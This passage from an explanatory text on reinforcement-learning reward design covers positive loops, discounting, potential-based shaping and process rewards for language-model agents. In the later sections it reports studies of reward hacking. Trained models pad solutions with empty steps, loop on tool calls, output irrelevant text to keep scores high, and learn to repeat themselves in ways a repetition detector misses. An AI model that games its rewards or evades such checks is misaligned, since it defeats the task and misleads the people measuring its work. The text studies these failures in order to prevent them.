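Some trainers adapted. Most of those at discount factors of 0.99 and 1 gave more punishment than praise, and one trainer at 0.9 complained that the robot hardly responded to the reward key. But adapting often failed to prevent positive loops. The rewards of 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one, including those of half the trainers who had mostly punished.

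### Discounting as a partial cure

Discounting makes the value of an endless loop finite, so a large enough prize can beat it. The loop can still be worth a great deal, however. Knox and Stone give the example of a loop that pays 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, going round it for ever is worth

$$0.5+0.5\times0.99+0.5\times0.99^2+\dots=\frac{0.5}{1-0.99}=50.$$

The courier is in this position when sorting gives a reward of 0.5. The table compares sorting forever with delivering immediately, for the usual prize of 10 and for a prize of 100.

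| Discount factor | Sort for ever | Deliver, prize 10 | Deliver, prize 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −1.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 2.5 | 61.5 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 4.7 | 91.2 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 5.0 | 94.6 |

With a prize of 10, no discount factor makes the courier deliver. If the factor is low, the prize is too far away to justify the first four actions, and if it is high, the loop is worth too much. With a prize of 100, the courier delivers promptly for any factor between about 0.40 and 0.995. Discounting therefore works only for a range of factors that depends on the prize, the length of the task and the reward for the loop.

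The effect of a discount factor also depends on how long each step takes. Knox and Stone found that earlier projects with human trainers had all discounted heavily, mostly with factors between 0 and 0.9. One used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of its value. In the grid experiment, a step took about 800 milliseconds, so at the same factor a reward one second away kept nearly 99% of its value.

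Heavy discounting also changes what a trainer can teach. An agent with a discount factor of 0 takes whatever action the trainer would praise most at that moment, so the trainer has to teach every step of the route. A reward at the goal alone would guide the agent only on the last step.

Discounting can also make a loop attractive when it loses reward overall. The agent described earlier, for example, stayed put for a reward of −1 per step rather than take the penalty for leaving. A discount factor closer to 1 fixes that example, but Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* that raising the factor is not always enough when the environment contains loops. In their example, an agent in state A can stay there or move to B, with a reward of −1 either way. From B it can finish, also for −1, or return to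 A for a reward equal to the discount factor $\gamma$. Finishing from A has a total reward of −2. Each loop from A to B and back totals $-1+\gamma$, which is negative, so repeating it forever gives a total of minus infinity.

The discounted sums give the opposite ranking. The return to A comes one step later, so its reward counts as $\gamma\times\gamma$, and the laps are together worth

$$\frac{-1+\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}=-1.$$

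Finishing is worth $-1-\gamma$, which is less than looping is worth for every positive $\gamma$. The discounted agent therefore never finishes, however close its discount factor is to 1.

This example works because the reward for returning to A rises with $\gamma$. If that reward is fixed at 0.9, the agent finishes for any factor above about 0.966. So the example shows that no single discount factor is safe for every environment, but raising the factor can still work in a particular one. For runs of limited length, a high enough factor always works. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that if the only reward is for a successful finish and the agent has finitely many policies to choose from, a high enough factor also makes a shortest successful path optimal. Positive loops are different because raising the factor only makes them more valuable.

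Yin and colleagues propose giving the end state a value. In their example, a value of $2/\gamma$ raises the discounted worth of finishing, starting from A, to $-1+\gamma$, which is more than −1, so the agent finishes. But they aim to match the ranking by total reward, which may not favour finishing. If every reward is positive, they recommend lowering the value of the end state so that the agent stays away from it. That suits balancing a pole, where the run ends when the pole falls, but it would stop a courier from delivering.

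### Sending the agent back to the start

Knox and Stone found another remedy, which is evidence against adding up rewards only until the agent stops at the goal. They repeated the grid experiment as a continuing task, in which the robot went back to the start and carried on whenever it reached the water. The value of reaching the water now included the rewards the robot received after its return. This time they analysed 107 trainers.

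The link between high discount factors and failure largely disappeared. Performance was similar at factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, and the share of robots that reached the water five times was highest at 0.99. More praise was no longer associated with worse performance, and at factors of 0.9 or less it was associated with better performance. Only the group without discounting did worse, which is unsurprising because any policy that keeps earning praise then has an infinite total reward.

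The courier example shows why the change helps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the usual prize of 10, sorting forever is worth 50 and a single delivery is worth 4.7. If each delivery leads to a new parcel, delivering repeatedly is worth 96, because the courier no longer gives up all future reward when it delivers.

The change also makes it harmless to raise every reward by the same amount. Doing so favours longer runs in a task that ends, but it doesn't alter the ranking of policies in a continuing one. The increase has to be roughly even across rewards, since sorting at 1.2 per round would still beat repeated delivery.

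Repeating a task can also change the best way to do it, as with the cautious and fast strategies for playing a series of games. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) analyses when two versions of a task have the same solution. In one, the agent tries to reach the goal once at the lowest total cost. In the other, it receives a bonus $B$ each time it reaches the goal, returns to the start, and tries to minimise its long-run average cost. The same route is best in both versions only for some values of $B$.

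For example, suppose one route to the goal costs 10 and takes 10 steps, another costs 12 and takes 6, and a loop elsewhere costs 0.1 per step. For a single trip, the first route is best. When the trips repeat, the first route's average cost per step is $(10-B)/10$, which is lower than the loop's only if $B$ is more than 9. The second route averages $(12-B)/6$, and it becomes better than the first if $B$ is more than 15, because the agent finishes sooner and collects the bonus more often. The bonus must be between 9 and 15 for the first route to remain best. If the loop instead gave a reward of 0.6 per step, the lower limit would be 16, and no bonus would make the first route best.

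Despite this complication, the continuing version lets the agent look far ahead, which Knox and Stone found useful. They tested each robot that had learned to reach the water from ten squares away from the best route. Of the 19 successful robots with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten squares. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route, nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 at a factor of 0.9, one of 12 without discounting, and none at lower factors. Robots with higher discount factors seem to have learned where the goal was as well as how to get there, although they may also have seen more of the grid during training.

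### Where the problem returned

In the grid experiments so far, the robot updated its estimates for all 30 squares about 40 times per step, so it nearly always followed the best policy for the rewards it had learned. Updating every state this often is impossible in a large environment, where agents usually concentrate on states near their current position. Knox and Stone tested a robot that planned this way, considering possible paths of 40 steps from where it stood.

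This brought the problem back, even though the task was continuing and the discount factor was 0.99. The median robot took 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 for the robot that updated every square. Knox and Stone suspect that praise was again responsible. All estimates start at zero, and a generous trainer soon raises them for the squares that the robot has visited. Unvisited squares stay at zero, so the robot returns to familiar places and never gets near the goal, where the trainer could show it something better.

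With this kind of planning, the continuing version had no clear advantage over the one that ended at the water. It may have made good behaviour more stable. Four of 11 robots in the continuing version went back to slower routes after finding the fastest one, compared with seven of nine in the version that ended, but the numbers are small.

The results for the simulated car were also mixed. Its learning algorithm, too, concentrated on nearby states. Converting the task to a continuing one improved performance at every discount factor of 0.3 or more, by an average of 153 steps per attempt at 0.99. Even so, performance declined as the discount factor rose above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9.

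A final experiment added a pit closer to the start than the water was. Without the pit, a trainer could get good behaviour in the version of the task that ended at the water by punishing every move, since the robot could escape punishment only by reaching the goal. When a pit also ends the run, a robot that receives only punishment does best to jump in. The continuing version with full updates again gave the best results.

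When falling into the pit or reaching the water ended the run, the robot that planned only locally did better than the one that updated every square. Knox and Stone suggest that the local planner was less likely to find the positive loops. A weaker optimiser can therefore do better on the task when the objective is wrong. For practical use, they recommended agents that give most weight to immediate reward, and they left far-sighted agents that learn from human trainers for further research.

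### Bonuses that cancel round a loop

The bicycle circled because it earned a reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away. Potential-based shaping, the method that Ng, Harada and Russell propose, corrects this imbalance. The designer gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in the score. Without discounting, the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

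$$F(s,s')=\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Suppose the agent passes through states $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_n$. Its bonuses add up to

$$\bigl(\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\bigr)+\bigl(\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\bigr)+\dots+\bigl(\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_{n-1})\bigr)=\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. In a loop, $s_n$ equals $s_0$, so the sum is zero. If the bicycle's potential is minus its distance from the goal, the agent loses as much riding away from the goal as it gained riding toward it. If the footballer's potential is 1 when the player touches the ball and 0 otherwise, the player loses a point each time it breaks contact, and tapping the ball repeatedly earns nothing.

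With a discount factor $\gamma$, the bonus has to be

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

and the discounted sum over a run of $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero in an endless run. The bonuses then add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ under every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

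The extra $\gamma$ is easy to leave out. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a set of test environments for robots, the agent receives the reduction in its distance to the goal, multiplied by a constant. Moving away loses as much reward as approaching gains, so the rewards around a loop sum to zero without discounting. But with a discount factor of 0.99 and a constant of 1, moving one unit closer and then one unit back gives a discounted return of $1-0.99=0.01$. With the corrected bonus and potentials of 0 and 1, the agent would receive 0.99 and then −1, for a discounted return of $0.99-0.99=0$.

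Ng, Harada and Russell prove that a potential-based bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the transition probabilities and original rewards are. They also prove that for any other bonus that depends on the state, the action and the next state, there is an environment in which it makes the wrong policy optimal.

The theorem implies that potential-based shaping also preserves the faults of the original rewards. If sorting already earns a reward of 0.5, the shaping bonus does not change that, so the courier still sorts forever. Shaping keeps the designer's hints from creating new positive loops, but it does not remove existing ones.

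### When the run ends

For a run that ends, the sums above still contain the potential of the final state. Without discounting, this does no harm if all runs end at the same potential, but it matters if their final potentials can differ. Suppose the bicycle starts 1,000 metres from the goal, its potential is minus its distance from the goal, and it falls over after travelling 100 metres towards it. If the run ends with the potential at −900, the bonuses add up to 100, compared with 1,000 for a bicycle that arrives. This may help the agent learn, but it changes the objective by adding a reward for getting close.

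The usual solution is to set the potential to zero wherever a run can end. For the fallen bicycle, the last bonus is then $0-(-900)=900$, which brings its total to 1,000, the same as for arriving. This large bonus for falling keeps the comparison fair, though it looks absurd, because any reason to prefer arriving then has to come from the original rewards. The same rule applies to a stop action and to a time limit that ends the run.

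With discounting, the potential of the end state can matter even if every run ends at the same goal. Yin and colleagues point out that if two finite runs have different lengths, some potential for the end state will reverse their order. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, one run takes 2 steps and has a discounted reward of 5, and another takes 10 steps and has a discounted reward of 6, so the longer run is better. If the goal has a potential of 10, shaping adds 8.1 to the shorter run and about 3.5 to the longer one, apart from the starting potential that both share, which makes the shorter run better. Setting the goal's potential to zero avoids this.

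A run that never ends causes a different problem under total reward. Suppose sorting and waiting give zero reward, and the courier's potential rises by 3 with each completed stage and drops to zero on delivery. If the courier delivers, it gains 3 four times and then loses 12, so its total is still 5. If it completes four stages and then waits forever, it never loses the 12, and its total is $-4+12=8$. The best policy is now to complete the four stages and never deliver.

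For undiscounted tasks, Ng, Harada and Russell avoid this by assuming that every policy eventually ends the run. A designer who can't rely on this assumption can give each wait a negative reward, so that an endless run has a total reward of minus infinity. Discounting with the corrected bonus also works. At a discount factor of 0.99, each wait after the fourth stage has a bonus of $0.99\times12-12=-0.12$, and an endless series of waits has a discounted total of −12, which cancels the earlier gain.

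### What shaping can speed up

Shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but a good potential can make that policy much easier to find. Suppose waiting and sorting each have a reward of −1, and the potential of each state equals the total reward that the courier can still earn from it. The potentials before the five delivery actions are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the potential after delivery is 0. Each of the first four actions has a shaped reward of $-1+1=0$, and the fifth has $9-9=0$, while waiting or sorting has a shaped reward of −1. The courier can therefore choose correctly by comparing immediate shaped rewards.

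A designer who knew these values would not need the agent to learn, so in practice the potential is a guess. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that for several common algorithms, a learner that receives the shaping bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with the potentials added to its initial estimates. The two learners also behave identically under a broad class of action-selection rules. A bad guess can therefore slow learning, because the agent has to unlearn it from experience.

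## Step-by-step rewards for language-model agents that use tools

A language model works as an agent when it can use tools. It might open a file, run a command or look at a frame of a video, read the result and decide what to do next. Developers call each response from the model a turn, and one turn can include several tool calls. Fixing a bug in a large program may take a hundred turns, and often the agent receives a single reward at the end, called an outcome reward. For example, the reward might be 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't.

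With an outcome reward alone, every turn in a run gets the same credit. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a successful run may include redundant exploration, while a failed one may have found the fault and repaired part of it. Developers therefore often add process rewards, which are given for individual steps. In many systems, a second language model judges how useful each step was.

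A step can look useful without bringing the task closer to completion. Suppose finishing earns 1 and each sensible-looking inspection earns 0.1. An agent that makes 30 unnecessary inspections earns 3 from them, three times the reward for finishing. If the agent maximises its total reward, inspecting is a positive loop, just as sorting was for the courier. Such an agent farms the process reward, meaning that it collects rewards for steps that do not advance the task.

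### The video-editing experiment

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, October 2026) compared the two kinds of reward by training Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, to edit film trailers. The model trained on 716 tasks and was tested on 81 tasks from films it had not seen in training. Depending on the task, the agent had to choose the shots for part of a trailer, put them in order, decide where each shot starts and ends, or finish the sound and transitions. The last type, called Fine Cut, took the untrained model 87 turns, compared with 15 to 22 for the others. Each run was limited to 100 turns and also had limits on the amount of text.

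The outcome reward was a score from 0 to 1 for the edit the agent delivered. One version of the model trained on this reward alone. In two other versions, a separate model also scored every turn. It gave +1 for new and relevant information, a verified correction or an edit that advanced the task, 0 for routine operations and status reports, and −1 for errors and persistent repetition. In the fixed version, this process reward had a weight of 0.5 for all 50 training updates. In the decaying version, the weight stayed at 0.5 for 20 updates and then fell to zero by update 30.

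| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Turns per run | Tool calls per run | Runs that hit a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 41.7 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process reward | 0.334 | 0.239 | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Decaying process reward | 0.447 | 0.293 | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

The fixed process reward more than tripled the number of tool calls, and nearly half the runs reached a limit before the agent finished. Late in training, the model kept gathering evidence but often failed to commit to a result, and a missing result scores zero. On the shot-selection task, its score fell to 0.482, compared with 0.657 for the untrained model and 0.478 for selecting every available shot.

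The process reward kept rising during training while the outcome reward fell after update 30, so the model was getting better at what the judge rewarded. The decaying version started from a copy of the fixed version after update 20, so the difference between them arose later. But Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, and they chose when to reduce the weight after seeing the fixed version's training curves, so a different task might need a different schedule.

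### Paying for activity without adding it up

The positive-loop argument does not fully explain these results, because the training method did not add up the process rewards over a run. It was a version of GRPO that also compared each turn with the same-numbered turn in the model's seven other attempts at the task. The training signal for turn $t$ of attempt $i$ was

$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{out}}+\lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

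where $A_i^{\text{out}}$ is the usual GRPO signal from the final scores, $\lambda$ is the weight of the process reward, and $r_{i,t}$ is the judge's score for the turn. The mean and standard deviation of the scores at that turn are $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$. A longer run does not collect a larger sum under this formula.

It can still discourage finishing. Suppose that at turn 40, the agent finds something new in seven attempts and scores 1 in each, while in the eighth it reports that its work is done and scores 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the process term for the closing turn is about −2.5, or −1.24 after multiplying by 0.5. If half the attempts succeed completely and half fail completely, a successful attempt has an outcome term of about +0.94. The two terms would then add up to about −0.30 for the closing turn of a successful attempt, and training would make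 that turn less likely.

The experiment does not test this explanation. Zhao and colleagues suggest more generally that the model overused the behaviour the judge rewarded until it ran out of turns. The example does resemble an agent that considers only immediate reward. The trainer of such an agent has to praise every correct action, including the one that ends the task.

On Fine Cut, the fixed process reward did better than the outcome reward alone, scoring 0.239 against 0.201. One reason may be that the extra activity was less disproportionate there. The model trained with the fixed process reward took about 85 turns on Fine Cut, close to the untrained model's 87. On the other three task types it took 70 to 85 turns, while the model trained only on outcomes needed 32 to 38.

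Zhao and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the quality of individual turns. On Fine Cut, the judge rated 36% of the untrained model's turns as harmful and 17% as useful, so a typical run mixed the two. On the other types, only 9% to 12% were harmful. An outcome reward can't distinguish good turns from bad ones within a run, so the judge's scores may have added more information on Fine Cut. This would also explain why the decaying version's advantage was concentrated there. On the other three types, it averaged 0.568, close to the 0.559 for the outcome reward alone.

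### Repeated steps in mathematical reasoning

Researchers had already seen process-reward farming in models that solve mathematics problems without tools. These models write their solutions in steps, and a process reward model is trained to estimate whether each step is correct. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added these estimates to the reward for a correct final answer. The objective here was a sum, so every step with a positive score increased it.

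When trained with a process reward added to the outcome reward, the small model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct learned to write long series of empty steps, some only a single word or an emoji. In one example, meaningless steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but there were so many that they totaled 146. A correct answer had a weight of 5, so about 33 empty steps at 0.15 were worth as much as solving the problem. Accuracy on a standard set of problems was 24.9% before training, 30.6% after training with the outcome reward alone, and 11.2% after the first pass through the training data with the process reward added.

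Gao and colleagues propose two changes to the step scores. The clip rule subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r'_k=\min(r_k-\eta,\,0).$$

A step can then lose reward but never earn any. The delta rule gives each step its own score minus the next step's, $r_k-r_{k+1}$, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last receives only the outcome reward. When these rewards are added up, every step score except the first cancels, much as the potentials cancel in potential-based shaping.

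*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) values a solution by its lowest step reward instead of the sum of its step rewards. The idea comes from how people already used process reward models to choose between finished answers. A chain of reasoning with one false step is usually wrong, however good the other steps are.

Suppose a solution has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7. The table shows the total process reward under each rule for this solution, and for the same solution with ten unnecessary steps inserted after the first. The clip rule uses a threshold of 0.5.

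| Rule | Original solution | Ten extra steps scored 0.6 | Ten extra steps scored 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Clip | −0.2 | −0.2 | −3.2 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Only summing the step scores rewards the agent for adding unnecessary steps. But if the extra steps score 0.6, the other rules don't penalise them, just as a reward of zero doesn't penalise waiting. The incentive to finish therefore has to come from the outcome reward.

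Gao and colleagues tested their rules on artificial solutions that repeated a step or had nonsense added at the end. Both rules limited the reward for repetition, and under the clip rule the reward fell as the repetition grew. Neither a constant penalty per step nor adjusting the rewards for length reliably solved the problem.

The two rules prevented the collapse in training, but their benefit over the outcome reward alone, which gave 30.6% accuracy, was small. Accuracy was 30.3% with clip, 30.7% with delta and 31.4% with both.

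### A minimum that rewards doing less

Cheng and colleagues compared the sum and the minimum of the step scores when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. They attribute one form of the failure to the process reward model, which gave high scores to sentences about how to approach a problem and negative scores to incorrect calculations, so the model being trained learned to plan without attempting a solution.

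With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. The best saved version averaged 49.3% on five sets of problems, compared with 48.3% for training on correct answers alone. At step 270, however, the process reward rose sharply while the number of correct answers fell, as the model had begun to write nothing or something irrelevant, such as "Happy Birthday."

Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model, which scores each step from the text so far and doesn't account for the answer ending there. The minimum also favors such answers, because an additional step can lower it but never raise it. One harmless sentence with a score of 0.9 therefore beats a complete solution with a weak step at 0.3. The rule replaces the incentive to pad with an incentive to stop early, as a stop action with no penalty does when continuing the task is penalized.

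A change in how they compared answers had a similar effect. Their first method subtracted an average score for every step, which penalized answers with many steps. The model then put everything into one very long step, leaving no separate steps to judge.

The best remedy in Cheng and colleagues' experiments was to check the final answer for a tenth of the problems and use only process rewards for the rest. With the minimum rule, this raised the average to 53.3%. In another experiment, however, with a different model and doubled process rewards, the model began to produce long, repetitive answers that the checker still marked as correct. Training collapsed within five updates after these answers appeared. When the researchers withheld the reward from answers that a repetition detector flagged, the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the detector missed.

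### Caps and conditions

For agents that use tools, a simple precaution is to cap the total process reward. Like rewards for events that can happen only once, this prevents an agent from collecting more and more reward by repeating calls in a loop. Capping the size of each reward does not prevent this, because the agent can still collect many small ones. If each tool call earns 0.1 and the total from tool calls is capped at 0.5, the sixth call earns nothing, and a reward of more than 0.5 for finishing exceeds the most the agent can get from tool calls.

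*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) keeps the process reward smaller than the outcome reward. Its agents repair software and carry out command-line tasks. The agent first makes a plan with several stages, and each stage later receives a process reward of +1 or −1 depending on whether it achieved its goal. The outcome reward is also +1 or −1. The process reward has a weight of 0.5 if the run succeeded and 0.2 if it failed. A step in a failed run can therefore receive at most $-1+0.2=-0.8$, while a step in a successful run receives at least $1-0.5=0.5$, before any penalties.

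Farming the stage rewards can make one failed run look better than another, but not better than a successful run. Wang and colleagues use stage rewards on tasks that the agent fails in every attempt or completes in at least 75% of them. If every attempt fails, the outcome reward is the same for all of them, so only the process rewards distinguish the attempts, and the limit on the weight gives no protection against farming. They argue that the limit defends against farming but did not test training without it.

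Another option is to make process rewards conditional on success. Cui and colleagues compared their own method with one called G-RA, which rewards well-formed and well-chosen tool calls only if the final reward reaches a threshold. Under this rule, an agent that loops to collect process rewards gets none in a failed run, but it can still collect them in a successful one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults, the agent trained with G-RA repaired 57.9%, compared with 58.2% for the outcome reward alone, and took 107 turns instead of 114. The comparison did not measure this kind of reward farming.

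### Penalties without rewards

Wang and colleagues also give each tool call a reward of either zero or −1, to discourage a specific form of reward farming. A language model helps judge whether a stage has achieved its goal, and one goal might be to try a repair several times. An agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test repeatedly without changing anything. Simple programs therefore check for repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar patterns. If they find one, the reward for that step becomes −1 or lower, even in a successful run.

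The agent now loses reward each time it goes round a loop that these programs recognise. If they don't recognise the loop, the agent gains nothing extra from this part of the reward, which is never positive, but the loop can still influence the judge.

Wang and colleagues tested this remedy directly by repeating a 30-step training run on software repair with the penalties removed and everything else unchanged. The agent then used 66.8% more repeated commands than the untrained model, and 18.7% more tool calls than the agent trained with penalties. It filled its runs with placeholder commands and repeated reading. Its success rate was 49.4%, compared with 56.0% with the penalties and 44.0% for the untrained model. With the penalties, the repeated commands almost disappeared. However, the programs that imposed the penalties also counted the repetitions, so the count would miss any new form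 of farming they were not designed to detect.

### Paying for a change in progress

*SWE-MILE*, the method of Cui and colleagues, rewards each action by the change it makes to a weighted score of progress on a software task, as in potential-based shaping. The score has two parts. The first is the proportion of relevant files that the agent has seen, where finding a file's name counts as 0.2 and reading its contents counts as 1. The second is the proportion of initially failing tests that now pass, with a deduction if the agent has broken tests that passed before.

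Reading the same file again earns no reward, because the agent has already seen it. Breaking a feature and then repairing it earns no net reward, because the penalty and the reward cancel. Cui and colleagues add a small share of later rewards to the credit for each action, but not enough to make sabotage worthwhile. Suppose an agent breaks all the tests it has just repaired, for a penalty of 0.2, and repairs them again on its next turn. The breaking action receives $0.2\times0.9\times0.2=0.036$ from the later repair, so its credit is −0.164.

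The cancellation is less exact in the version for writing whole programs from scratch, because Cui and colleagues limit how much one action can change the reward, counting at most six lost tests or three gained ones. If an agent breaks ten tests at once, the loss counts as six. If it then repairs them in four steps of three, three, three and one, the gain counts as ten. The process rewards for breaking and repairing the tests therefore add up to a gain, but the credit for the breaking action is still negative, so training discourages the agent from breaking the tests in the first place.

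Cui and colleagues argue that their rewards prevent farming, but the main evidence is indirect. On SWE-bench Verified, their agent repaired 63.8% of the faults in an average of 82 turns. Without the progress rewards, it repaired 59.4% and took an average of 116 turns. The rewards could have made runs shorter and more successful by giving the agent less reason to pad its work, or simply by teaching it to find the right file sooner. Counting how often the agent reread files, or broke and then repaired tests, would distinguish the two explanations.

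### Progress that depends on earlier steps

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to tasks whose parts depend on one another. In an online shop, for example, choosing the right size helps little if the product is wrong. A language model reads each finished run and marks where the agent met a requirement, broke it or repaired it. The score is the share of requirements that the agent currently meets, and a requirement counts for less while something it depends on is broken. The reward for each step is the change in this score.

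An agent earns nothing for meeting the same requirement twice, and without discounting or limits on the size of a reward, the rewards over any loop back to the same score sum to zero. In most of their experiments, however, Chen and colleagues limited each reward to between −0.3 and 0.3. Suppose a purchase has five requirements: the product type, the price and three options, such as colour, size and scent. If an agent has met all five and then leaves the page, it loses the three options and its score falls by 0.6, but the penalty is only 0.3. If it returns and selects the options again one at a time, it earns 0.2 for each, or 0.6 in total, so it gains 0.3 by leaving and returning.

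In the shopping experiments, the training method counts later rewards towards the value of each step, so this gain could encourage the agent to leave the page. Discounting would reduce the gain, and the agent gets it only after completing the loop. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that limits and discounting can disrupt the cancellation, and they do not claim that their rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

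They also checked how often their scoring rule rewarded damage. In annotated runs of household and mathematics tasks, 5,593 steps only broke requirements, and the score rose after just one of them. This suggests that a single harmful step rarely earns a reward. But the check looked at steps individually, so it does not measure how often an agent gains overall by breaking something and then repairing it, as in the shopping example.

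An experiment with question answering shows a different weakness. The agent could search for documents before it answered, and its score rose as it found the facts it needed. When Chen and colleagues used only these progress rewards in the step-by-step part of the training signal, the agent eventually searched repeatedly without answering. Once it had found the facts, further searches added no reward, but they brought no penalty either. The agent may therefore have been in the same position as the courier that completes four stages of a delivery and then waits without being penalized.

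Chen and colleagues also tried separate rewards for committing to an answer. With these alone, the agent stopped searching. With both kinds of reward, it answered 41.6% of new questions correctly, compared with 39.5% for the method without either.

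## How an objective comes apart from the task it stands for

A proxy objective is a measurable objective that a designer uses in place of the intended task, as a school uses exam marks in place of learning. For an agent that collects rewards, the designer chooses what earns reward, how to combine the rewards, and what ends the run. A mistake in any one of these choices can make the proxy a poor match for the task, even if the other two are right.

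Suppose the warehouse gains 10 when the parcel arrives and loses 1 for each action the courier takes, including waiting and sorting. A policy's task score is the warehouse's expected net gain. An objective that matches the task uses these amounts as rewards, adds them up, and ends the run on delivery. Under this objective, delivering at once scores 5, the same as its task score. The courier can also try a shortcut, which takes one action half the time and 15 actions otherwise, so its task score is 2.

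Each row of the table changes one of the designer's choices and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the objective | Proxy score for delivering at once | Alternative policy | Its proxy score | Its task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting earns 0.5 instead of −1 | 5 | Sort 100 times, then deliver | 55 | −95 |
| The single-run average replaces the total | 1 | Take the shortcut | 4.3 | 2 |
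| A stop action ends the run, and delivery does not | 5 | Deliver, then take the parcel back and redeliver it 50 times | 405 | −95 |

In every row, the alternative scores higher than prompt delivery on the proxy but lower on the task. The shortcut has a single-run average of 9 when it works and −1/3 when it doesn't, which gives an expected value of 4.3. The courier that redelivers loses 1 by taking the parcel back and earns 9 by handing it over again, so each round adds 8.

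A designer could prevent the repeated deliveries by ending the run at the first delivery or by rewarding only the first. The division therefore shows where a repair would work, but it does not always identify a single mistake.

### The boat race

In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect the aim, and had included the game in an internal set of racing tests.

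The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players and higher than any score it could have reached by completing the course normally.

The fault is in what earns reward: finishing the race earns nothing, so no way of adding up the points can make it count. Under total reward, circling is a positive loop. The long-run average gives no weight to a race that the boat finishes once, while circling earns points forever. Under the single-run average, the boat would leave the lagoon only if the course gave more points per action. Even then, it would be following the targets and would have no reason to cross the finishing line. Discounting would not give it a reason either.

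Google DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that was not potential-based and so changed the best policy. This description also places the fault in what earns reward, but it suggests that the agent had a separate reward for finishing. In OpenAI's account, the points were the only reward. If so, making them sum to zero over each loop would have stopped the circling but would not have rewarded the boat for racing. The designer would also have had to add a reward for finishing and a penalty for each step.

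### When two rewards are hackable

A measure tends to stop reflecting what it was meant to measure once somebody optimises it. People often call this pattern Goodhart's law, after a 1975 paper on monetary policy by Charles Goodhart. It also occurs in human institutions, such as universities that have rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and rise in the rankings.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal version. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected discounted sums of two rewards under policy $\pi$. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

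$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

In words, switching from one policy to the other would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. A switch that leaves either reward unchanged does not count. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy reward cannot make the agent worse at the task.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, the rewards are unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the task. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

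The safe version stays safe only if the robot does not choose at random. Suppose it can also clean the attic with probability one half and do nothing otherwise. This scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the task, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the task. The rewards are now hackable, because switching from cleaning only the kitchen to the random choice raises the proxy score and lowers the task score.

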